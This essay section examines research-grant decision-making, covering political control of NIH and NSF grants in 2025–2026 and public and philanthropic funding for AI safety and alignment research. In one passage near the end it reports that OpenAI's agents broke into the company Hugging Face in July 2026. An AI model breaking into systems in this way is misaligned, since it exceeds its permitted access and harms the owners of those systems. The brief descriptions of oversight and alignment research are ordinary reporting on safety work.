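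DARPA's supporters often cite the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet. Like the Hindsight and TRACES studies, that argument starts from a success and leaves out the failures. The evidence from ARPA-E is more systematic but covers only one agency. Directors there backed proposals that divided reviewers, with no clear short-term drawback. ARIA is too new for anyone to judge its results.

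Much also depends on who the managers are. A good one can back an idea that a panel would have rejected, but a bad one can spend tens of millions on a personal enthusiasm or on people he already knows. Gross and Bergstrom similarly warn that letting programme officers scout for talent could create new barriers for scientists from groups that have historically been left out. Managers' decisions also leave less of a record than those of panels, which produce scores and written reviews that others can inspect. The British Parliament made ARIA's records harder to see by exempting the agency from the Freedom of Information Act.

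## Who has the last word on a grant, 2025–2026

At NIH and NSF, officials decide which grants to award, and they have usually followed peer reviewers' advice. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has tried to give political appointees more say over which grants agencies award and to make grants easier to cancel. Its main proposal was still on hold in early December 2026.

### The cancellations of 2025

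On his first two days back in office, Trump signed orders against federal support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), efforts to bring in and support people from under-represented groups. That spring, NSF began cancelling grants that the administration said did not fit its policies. NIH also cancelled grants.

FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from April and May 2025 that the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They involve Zachary Terrell, one of several people at NSF from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The messages suggest that Terrell recommended cancelling grants from programmes Congress had required and used a list of grants from the Florida governor's office. On 19 May he wrote that the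 White House had just sent him a list of grants related to misinformation "that should be terminated".

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. After the records came out in October, a White House spokesperson said that Kratsios had been speaking for his own office. His statement could also be literally true because cancelling old grants is different from choosing new ones. Terrell's message is still good evidence that somebody in the White House picked out particular grants to end. It does not show how many of them NSF then cancelled, because the list is blacked out.

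Some grantees sued, and their chances have depended on the kind of claim they brought. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that a grantee who says the government punished a viewpoint can sue in an ordinary federal court under the First Amendment. A grantee whose complaint is really about the terms of the grant has to use the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Trump v. Thakur*, a case of the first kind, which left in place an injunction against some of the cancellations. The denial sets no national precedent, and another appeals court has lifted an injunction against the same two orders. If NSF cancelled the soil bacterium project because its priorities had changed, the biologist would find it hard to argue that the agency had punished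 a viewpoint, since the project is about DNA repair.

### More discretion, fewer grants

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed another order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. Its accountability provisions centre on a "senior appointee" at each agency, who would usually be someone the President had chosen. Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called the order the latest attempt to subvert peer review. Seger wrote for the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), whose members include many of the scientists who review proposals.

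NIH's decision to stop relying on paylines from January 2026 also gave officials more freedom. Scores close to a payline predict very little, which is a good scientific argument for the change. But an institute that funded every proposal ranked in the top 10 percent had little room to favour a project for political reasons, and anyone could see when it made an exception. With no payline, an official can pass over a well-scored proposal without having to explain an exception.

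NSF's new minimum of two reviewers also gives more influence to the official who reads the scores, because an average of fewer reviews is less reliable. If a single NSF review has a reliability of 0.3, as the 1981 experiment implies, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of two only 0.46.

Agencies have also been making fewer awards. *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Wesleyan Argus, says that NIH made 24 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and that the success rate for applications fell to 13 per cent. A neuroscientist told the newspaper that review panels now discuss only the top 30 per cent of proposals, down from 50 per cent. Congress refused the administration's request to cut NIH's budget by 41 per cent, so a smaller budget does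 not explain the fall.

One reason is that in 2025 NIH began paying for all the years of a grant at the start. Suppose an institute has $100 million a year and makes five-year grants that cost $1 million a year each. If it pays year by year, it can support 100 grants and start 20 new ones annually. If it switches to paying for new grants in full, the 80 older grants still take $80 million in the first year, leaving $20 million, enough for four new grants. As the older grants end, the number of new grants rises to 8, 12, 16 and then 20 again, but a laboratory whose grant runs out in the first year may not survive the shortage.

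At NSF the fall may be larger. At the July hearing George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, cited figures from a project called Grant Witness. They showed 55 per cent fewer NSF grants in the 2026 financial year than in 2024, and 30 per cent less money in total, which would make the average grant about 56 per cent larger. FedScoop does not explain how these figures were calculated. The 2026 financial year still had more than two months to run, so the figures exaggerate the fall if they compare it with the whole of 2024 rather than the same months. Kratsios did not dispute that awards had fallen. He said that the administration was making sure selections matched the President's budget, and that he would like the numbers to recover.

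Widder (2026), a long-time advocate for the agency, reports in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. Congress rejected a 57 per cent budget cut in January 2026 and gave NSF $8.75 billion. But the administration's request for 2027 would reduce the share of proposals that NSF funds from 19 per cent to 7 per cent. If each proposal takes 30 working days, applicants would then spend about 429 working days per award, up from about 158.

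In April 2026 the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board, which governs NSF, and the seats were still empty in September. NSF also had only an acting director. The 1950 Act had required Senate consent for Board appointments. Congress dropped that requirement in 2012, and Widder partly blames that decision for the dismissal. Senate confirmation would have given senators a say in who replaced the members, which might have made a mass dismissal less attractive, though it would not by itself have prevented one.

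### The proposed rule of May 2026

On 29 May, the President's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under Russell Vought, proposed its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The regulation would extend political control to grants across the government, from disaster relief to basic research, including NSF's grants for AI safety. According to *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026), the proposal would also turn what OMB now calls guidance into regulation.

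The main change before an award would be a review by political appointees. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), senior appointees or their designees would check whether every competitive grant "demonstrably" advanced the President's policy priorities, and nobody would review their judgment. The Center opposes the rule, but Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026) describes the same requirement.

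The biologist would have difficulty passing this test. Even if her study section ranked her proposal first and her institute's director wanted to fund it, she could not demonstrate that a study of DNA repair in a soil bacterium would advance any policy. She could mention antibiotic resistance, but the appointee might not find it persuasive.

Under OMB's proposal, an agency could end a grant "for convenience", even if the recipient had done nothing wrong, according to Ward & Berry's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grant Regulations*. This would extend agencies' current power to end a grant that no longer serves their priorities, which they can use only if the grant's terms allow it. The proposal would also limit the use of grant money for publication fees and international collaboration, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*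 (2026).

OMB accepted public comments until 13 July, and counts of them vary. *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change that would give political appointees say* (Kovac, 2026) reported on the last day that almost 300,000 had been sent and that, in one analysis, 94 per cent opposed the changes. A later headline that van Deelen links to gives more than 340,000. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, put the number at half a million in August, but Inside Higher Ed reported in the autumn that OMB had received "at least 164,000".

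Timing may explain the difference between 300,000 and 340,000, but not the lowest figure, which is one of the latest. That figure is a minimum and may count only the comments OMB had posted online by then, since agencies often group identical letters together. DeLauro's figure looks like a round number for all comments sent. Because people chose whether to comment, and scientific societies urged their members to, the 94 per cent shows how strongly scientists objected rather than what the public thinks.

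### Congress, NIH and NSF

Congress used its control of spending to delay the rule. *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold* (Kovac, 2026) describes a draft funding bill, released on 2 August, that would block the rule until 11 December. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, welcomed the block, and Congress passed it in September as part of a stopgap funding law.

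Later that month the White House considered a more direct way to control NIH. The New Republic's *Trump Prepares to Exert Even More Control Over Medical Research*, an openly hostile article that draws on *The New York Times*, says that Trump complained at a meeting that NIH had not done enough against Harvard and other elite universities. Officials then began drafting an order to create an outside committee that could veto NIH grants. The Daily Beast's *Trump's New Power Grab Revealed* adds that Vought and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, would have sat on the committee and that its decisions would have had to be unanimous, so Vought alone could have blocked any grant.

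On 22 September Collins urged the White House to drop the plan. The next day an unnamed person told Roll Call that it had. *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reported that the plan might still return in another form.

NSF had meanwhile drafted new grant rules that followed OMB's proposal. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress that NSF and other agencies were getting around the block by copying a rule that OMB could not yet finish. On 28 October NSF published a revised draft without the copied parts (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). FASEB (2026) welcomed the revision in a letter to NSF, saying that it reaffirmed merit review, allowed publication costs again, and no longer listed "changes in priorities" as a reason to end a grant.

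The retreat is incomplete. FASEB points out that the draft still refers to the government-wide rules on termination without saying which version applies. If OMB finishes its rule, the new powers could therefore apply to NSF's grants automatically. NSF could also end a grant immediately to protect the "interest of the government", a term the draft does not define.

On 3 December the block was due to expire in eight days. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB was preparing for another stopgap, until 31 March. The stopgap would delay the rule only if it renewed the block. Democrats had won control of the Congress that would begin in January, and Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) says DeLauro insisted that any final spending deal block the rule. Trump would still have to sign that deal. If the block lapsed first, OMB would have to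 respond to the comments before it could finish the rule, and opponents would probably sue.

### The administration's case

OMB argues that taxpayers' money should serve purposes that the law authorises and the public supports, and that elected leaders should ensure it does. Kilgore had also wanted public control of research, for very different ends. Truman's 1947 veto rested on a related principle, that private citizens should not control large sums of public money. Voters who dislike what an appointee does can vote against the President, but they have no comparable way to remove a study section.

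OMB's evidence for a problem at NSF comes from a 2024 Senate committee report. According to OMB's summary, more than 10 per cent of a sample of over 3,000 grants, worth over $2 billion, promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" perspectives. Read literally, that means a few hundred grants averaging several million dollars each, which is implausibly large for NSF, so the 3,000 were probably the grants the committee objected to. OMB also says the share of new grants with such a focus rose from 0.29 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2024.

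Even if the trend is real, the figure is probably weaker evidence about the research than OMB implies. NSF requires every applicant to address broader impacts, which have included wider participation in science since 1997. A chemist who promised to recruit students from poor areas might appear on such a list even if the research was ordinary chemistry. The requirement was the same in 2021, so it cannot explain the increase, but applicants may have changed how they wrote about it.

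OMB also presents the rule as a continuation of what it has done for every modern President. The precedents it lists, starting with the 1958 circular *Cost Principles for Educational Institutions*, mostly concern which costs a university may charge, how it administers grants, and how auditors check it. They are precedents for government control over how grantees spend money, but not for having an appointee approve each project.

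In July the White House published a 122-page report, *Science: A New Golden Age*. According to FedScoop, it calls for fundamental change in how the government allocates and assesses research money, and for using the whole federal research system to address national challenges. Kratsios told the House committee that the country should pursue large projects that only the government can organise. Estimates of high returns on civilian research, much of it NASA's, give his view some support.

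Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs that committee, suggested that merit review is biased because most academics lean left. He has a point about research on politically contested subjects, but such a bias seems unlikely to affect a panel's view of DNA repair. An appointee whose job is to advance the President's priorities would bring a political preference to every proposal, including those where the reviewers had none.

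### The scientists' reply

Wolfgang Ketterle, a Nobel laureate in physics whom Kovac quotes, objected that priorities come too late. His field, quantum science, is now a priority for the administration, but he says researchers spent 20 years laying its foundations before anyone could see that they would lead to new technology. An appointee who applied the proposed test during those years might have refused to fund it. The TRACES study found something similar in 1968, though both it and Ketterle's example start from a success. A government also cannot set priorities if it funds everything that might become one in 20 years.

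Martin Chalfie, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote that a peer-reviewed NIH grant had made his prize-winning work possible and that a political test would "destroy science". His grant shows that peer review can select prize-winning work, but not that an appointee would have rejected the same proposal. Elizabeth Jacobs of the campaign group Defend Public Health argued that any party could use these powers, which should worry the rule's supporters more. A Republican senator who trusts this administration's appointees would also be giving the same veto to those of the next Democratic administration.

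Peer-review panels have only ever advised on grants, so some critics overstate what the rule would change. Kovac, for example, writes that appointees, instead of the panels, would choose grants. Under the rule, appointees would replace or overrule officials who mostly have scientific training, and would be told to judge proposals by the President's priorities.

### Setting priorities, choosing projects and cancelling awards

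The dispute mixes three powers that different people could hold. The case for elected control is strongest for setting priorities. Weinberg's panel of microbiologists could not say whether the country needed more microbiology or more oceanography, and somebody has to decide. The government can do this openly by moving money between programmes and announcing the change before anyone applies. But Congress is elected too, so when Terrell recommended cancelling grants from programmes that Congress had required, he was setting one elected branch's priorities against another's.

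The case for officials choosing individual projects is weaker. The evidence on peer review does not rule out a role for them, and NIH's rare decisions to fund badly scored proposals seem to have turned out well. But staff who knew the science made those decisions, and no study has compared a political appointee's choices with a panel's. An appointee who swapped one proposal near the payline for another might do little harm. Vetoing a top-ranked proposal is riskier, because it could remove one of the few outstanding proposals that reviewers do seem to recognise.

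A veto also affects what applicants write. Boris Tezak, a biologist at Wesleyan University, studies how temperature determines the sex of reptiles. The Wesleyan Argus reports that he has had to alter the terminology in his proposals because agencies can flag words such as "sex" and "climate change". As a result, officials now get a less accurate description of the same research.

If appointees are to have a veto over grants, they should at least have to give reasons, as NSF has done since 1976 by sending applicants their reviews. An appointee who had to send the applicant a signed explanation would find it harder to use a presidential priority as a pretext for punishing a university.

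Of these powers, cancelling awards is the hardest to justify by a government's priorities. Suppose a five-year project produces its result only at the end, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling it each year. The project has a 59 per cent chance of finishing, and if it is cancelled, the public has paid for part of the work and gets no result. Universities would also hesitate to hire staff or admit doctoral students on a grant that might disappear. A change of government is not evidence about whether a project is working. DARPA's managers cancel projects too, but they do so when a team is failing, which saves money that would probably have been wasted.

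An agency still needs to be able to stop research that is fraudulent or dangerous. In its letter, FASEB proposes preserving that power while limiting other terminations. NSF would state any priority-based grounds for termination in the grant's terms from the start, and would end a grant without notice only in documented emergencies. Before stopping a multi-year project for any reason other than misconduct or a breach of its terms, NSF would have to record how much public money had already been spent and whether changing the project would be enough. An official outside the original chain of decision would hear any appeal.

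## Public grants for AI safety research, 2023–2026

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, meaning that they learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Britain later ran two large competitions, one on protecting society from AI's failures and the other on alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make systems do what people intend. Expert reviewers had a role in all three competitions, but the agency's staff had considerable say in the two British ones. NSF and the British alignment programme spent both public and private money.

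### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF planned to spend $20 million in two yearly rounds through its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Its partners were two American philanthropies, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. If that was the partners' whole contribution, philanthropy funded a quarter of the planned budget. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

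Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply. They could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years for a larger project. NSF expected to make at most five smaller awards and four larger ones in each round, which would cost $10 million if every winner got the maximum.

Applicants had to define safety for their whole system in plain English and list the conditions under which it would stay safe. They also had to propose a way to measure how safe it was and a plan for checking that the measurement worked. For example, a team working on a delivery robot might define "safe" as hitting a pedestrian less than once in ten million road crossings, provided the cameras work and the road is dry. The team could then estimate the collision rate from simulated crossings, including rare ones in which a child runs out, and compare the estimates with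 trials of a real robot. NSF required trials on a real system for the larger awards.

NSF asked for all this because machine learning is usually tested by measuring performance on a fixed set of examples. A robot could do very well on 10,000 ordinary crossings and still fail the first time a child runs out in front of it. NSF therefore wanted a mathematical proof, or analysis backed by experiments, that covered such cases. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. Its description of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about.

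NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total, or just under $1 million each on average. It had announced them by 12 December 2023, when Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, described the funded projects involving a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.

Most of the 11 projects concern machines that act in the physical world. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to look for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then improve the software. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something dangerous. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley focused on power grids. Only two projects are mainly about AI that generates text or other content. In one of them, Harvard researchers seek mathematical assurance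 that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour.

Open Philanthropy supported the NSF programme because of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but most of the first round's money went to work on cars, robots and similar systems. NSF's rules probably contributed to this. An applicant who could not write a precise specification had little to offer, and it is much easier to specify a safe distance from a pedestrian than what a chatbot's user wants. But engineers who work on robots and power grids were used to proving things about safety long before ChatGPT, so they might have done well under looser rules too.

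The deadline for the second round was 16 January 2024. One of the awards went to Bo Han of George Mason University for finding and repairing faults in self-driving software in near-collision traffic. The award runs from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems.

It is too early to say what the programme achieved, because three-year projects from the first round would finish around the end of 2026 and four-year projects a year later. NSF said the programme would succeed if developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Published papers alone cannot meet that test, so somebody would have to examine what developers do with the research several years from now. NSF offered only the two deadlines and has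 archived the call.

### Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. Its first grant programme focused more on institutions that were starting to use AI, such as hospitals, courts and banks, than on the models.

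According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, universities, businesses and non-profit organisations submitted more than 300 applications. Two experienced public grant funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers reduced the list to 82. An expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those 82 for merit and potential impact, and UK AISI chose 20, fewer than 7 per cent of all applications.

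This is a fairly conventional design. As at NSF, outside experts advise and officials make the final choice. The 20 winners are a varied group:

- Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them.
- A research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries.
- A team at Ulster University is looking at the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.
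- Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, at Oxford, are examining how AI should handle hard choices.

Few firms would pay for a public system of accident investigation, but other projects have more obvious customers. A hospital, for example, might well pay for the one on overseeing language models in clinical use.

Each grant was worth up to £200,000, so the programme awarded at most £4 million. The projects were supposed to produce findings within 12 months. UK AISI's *Grants* page still listed them as in progress in May 2026, but it also still advertised a webinar from June 2025, so it isn't good evidence that the projects ran late.

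In March 2025, UK AISI also opened a Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. It is for research that would not otherwise happen. The economic argument for public funding depends on the same condition, although applicants have an obvious reason to claim they meet it. The fund assigns an expert to help shortlisted applicants and pays grantees after they have done the work. UK AISI used both features again in a much larger programme that summer.

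### How the Alignment Project chose

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, with larger amounts possible, and access to cloud computing. Researchers could propose ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or ways to build systems that do not attempt such actions. UK AISI welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment, because it wanted ideas from other fields.

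UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on the timetable and results, and 200 on the budget. Only shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal. This can save a great deal of work when most applicants will fail. The actual figures were roughly 800 applicants, 101 shortlisted and 60 winners. If the short form took three days and the full proposal another 20, applicants would have spent about 74 days per award. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent about 267 days per award.

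UK AISI judged the short applications by five criteria:

- **Relevance:** the proposal addresses a clearly defined problem that matters for alignment.
- **Feasibility:** the plan is realistic for the time and money available, and allows for things going wrong.
- **Innovation:** the research goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** the project will produce something tangible, and there is a way for others to put it to use.
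- **Capacity:** the team has the skills to do the work, and its budget is reasonable.

An application had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). At NIH, a reviewer gives one overall mark, so an exciting idea can make up for a weak plan. Requiring five passes can exclude good proposals even when assessors are usually right. If a proposal deserves to pass every criterion, and assessors have a 90 per cent chance of recognising this on each one, it will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. The loss is smaller if the mistakes tend to occur together, as they would when one assessor dislikes the proposal.

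The experts who read the short applications were called research sponsors. UK AISI then assigned a sponsor to each shortlisted applicant for three or four weeks to help with the project's scope, methods, risks and budget. UK AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", because a sponsor who had picked a proposal out of hundreds and helped to rewrite it would naturally want it to win. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions.

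Under UK AISI's guidance, each funder could also review applications and score them by its own criteria. This is unusual for a government programme, and it could matter a good deal because some of the funders develop the AI systems being studied. A company might prefer a project that improves its training methods to one that could show those methods to be unsafe. UK AISI did not specify in its guidance how it would settle a disagreement between a funder and the panel.

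Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and applicants were due to hear about the shortlist only a week later, on 17 September. More than 800 applications arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If twenty sponsors had split the reading equally, each would have had to judge at least 40 proposals that week. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 applicants were shortlisted and 60 of them won funding. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5 per cent for all applicants and 59 per cent for those shortlisted.

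The most consequential decisions therefore came at the first stage, when sponsors rejected roughly 700 applications based on about 1,200 words each. The separate panel guarded against sponsors overrating a proposal, but it could not rescue a good one that a sponsor had rejected. Applicants rejected at this first stage also received no individual feedback, which NSF would have given them.

The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. UK AISI described three of them in some detail:

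- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another part checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget, since a designer can control this in a machine but not in a person.
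- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With today's procedures it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this makes it easier to steer training towards a safer result.

This programme focuses much more directly on the risks of advanced AI than NSF's first round did, and it draws on a wider range of people. It is too early to compare the two programmes' findings.

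### Payment in arrears and short projects

Unlike an ordinary grant, an Alignment Project grant pays out monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. Suppose a new non-profit wins a six-month grant of £600,000 and spends £100,000 a month, mainly on salaries. It has to fund the first month itself, and if UK AISI takes another month to process the claim, the non-profit needs £200,000 before any money arrives. A large university can manage that, but a small organisation might have to borrow. UK AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

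In its guidance, UK AISI recommended projects of four to six months but would consider longer ones. Because the projects were short, it would not pay for training or for equipment meant for long-term use, and it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Doctoral students could lead a project only if the university employed them. The agreement would end if the lead researcher moved to another university. A recipient who could not finish the work might have to return part of the money.

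Recipients own any inventions they make, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use them. This condition is sensible for safety methods, which do the most good when everyone adopts them.

Under these terms, UK AISI has far more control than Van Slyke claimed for NIH in 1946. The Alignment Project's sponsors help shape the plan, and its staff check progress before paying. In some respects, this arrangement resembles a contract more than a grant. But the researchers propose the projects, and UK AISI had no preference between theory and experiment or between immediate and long-term benefits.

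### Did the Alignment Project award £27 million?

When UK AISI announced the 60 winners in early 2026, it also announced another £12 million and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This brought the "total funding available" to £27 million, which was the size of the fund rather than the sum of the awards. By August, UK AISI stated on its *The Alignment Project* site that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

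The later statement is plausible. £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000 each, well within the range on offer, and "more than 60" suggests that UK AISI added a few projects after the announcement. The total may include computing credits as well as cash, since UK AISI's guidance lists both as forms of support, and credits may cost the company that donates them less than their stated value. UK AISI probably committed the whole fund in one round, but it may not have paid all of it out yet, because it pays recipients as their projects proceed.

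The late money made a large difference to the number of projects the programme could fund. At an average of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gives its contribution as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is a fifth of the total. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed UK AISI to fund more projects that had already passed review. This is believable for the first round, since OpenAI joined late. A company that pays for a fifth of a programme could still influence the next round without asking to, if the organisers want it to pay again.

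One reason OpenAI gives for funding independent researchers is that they are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans, and that would still be useful if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI's own researchers have access to its most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, so they concentrate on work that needs both.

Besides the British government, the backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to UK AISI. Britain's research agency ARIA also took part.

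### The second round that did not open

UK AISI promised in its announcement that applications for another round would open in summer 2026, and the project's site repeated this in March. By August the site said that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI did not explain the change there, but it had lost some of the people who ran the first round. In June, researchers from its alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment research group, set up a non-profit called Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, and two other members of the alignment team, and more of their colleagues were to follow. These departures may have made the programme hard to repeat, because it gives every shortlisted applicant an expert sponsor. This is a guess, and the funders' budgets may have mattered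 more.

A shortage of money at UK AISI itself seems less likely. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government had set aside £240 million for it in June 2025. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. UK AISI also tests AI models before release and employs more than 100 technical staff, so outside researchers will receive only an unclear part of the increase.

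The new money also has a different emphasis from the Alignment Project. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government said its AI security spending was needed to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from AI-enabled cyber, biological and other threats. techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for the increase, puts the whole security package at more than £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The other £295 million is for a biosecurity initiative, a national cyber defence scheme and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. These programmes address how people might misuse AI, or how AI might exploit weak software, more than how to give AI systems the right goals.

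### Philanthropic and company money

In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, much larger than any of the public programmes. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and that the remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

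Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to pursue several lines of alignment research at once, with AI systems doing much of the work. Its founders think none of these lines is very likely to succeed alone. They hope partial successes in one area will fill gaps in another, so they want the researchers in one organisation. They also chose to stay outside the AI companies, partly so they could speak freely if they found alignment harder than the companies assumed.

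The table compares the main sources of money.

| Programme | Who paid | Amount | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with philanthropic funders | $20 million planned | – | 11 in the first round |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | UK AISI | At most £4 million | Over 300 | 20 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Over £27 million | Over 800 | Over 60 |
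| Resolution's grant | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | – | 1 |

The two British programmes in the table come to about $42 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. NSF's $20 million brings the total to about $62 million, some of it private money. Resolution's full grant is about 2.6 times that total, and the guaranteed part alone is about 1.7 times.

The balance between public and philanthropic funding had looked very different a year earlier. When the Alignment Project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year, less than the new British fund's roughly $20 million. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its own main funder.) The $12 million estimate isn't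 strictly comparable with Resolution's grant, because it covers one year and a narrow category, while Resolution will presumably spend its grant over several years. Even so, philanthropic funding has clearly grown much faster than these public grants.

Coefficient is also faster. Resolution says Coefficient confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation. The Alignment Project planned to decide eight to ten weeks after its application deadline, which is quick for a government; NSF can take six months. Coefficient was faster partly because it was considering a single organisation with well-known leaders, while UK AISI had to compare more than 800 applications from people it mostly did not know. A researcher without such a reputation would have had a much better chance of being considered by the Alignment Project.

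AI companies give outside researchers far less than this. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023, has a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. One of these projects was a University of Illinois study of the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. The companies also do their own safety research, but they choose the topics and decide whether to publish.

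Future philanthropic money may depend on those same companies. Resolution expects much more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors who will become rich when Anthropic goes public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a similar point about Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood relies on a $36 million grant, about as much as the whole Alignment Project, and the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. If those companies' share prices fell, donors would have less to give, and organisations that had relied on donations to hire staff would seek public grants at the same time.

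## Does the peer-reviewed grant suit AI safety research?

AI companies fund a good deal of safety research, and a public grant adds nothing if it pays for work a company would have done anyway. The case for publicly funding this field therefore depends on who gains from each kind of research.

### Who gains from safety research

Some safety research also improves products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. RLHF began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have good reason to pay for it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human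 feedback was the most common topic, accounting for 39 per cent of the papers.

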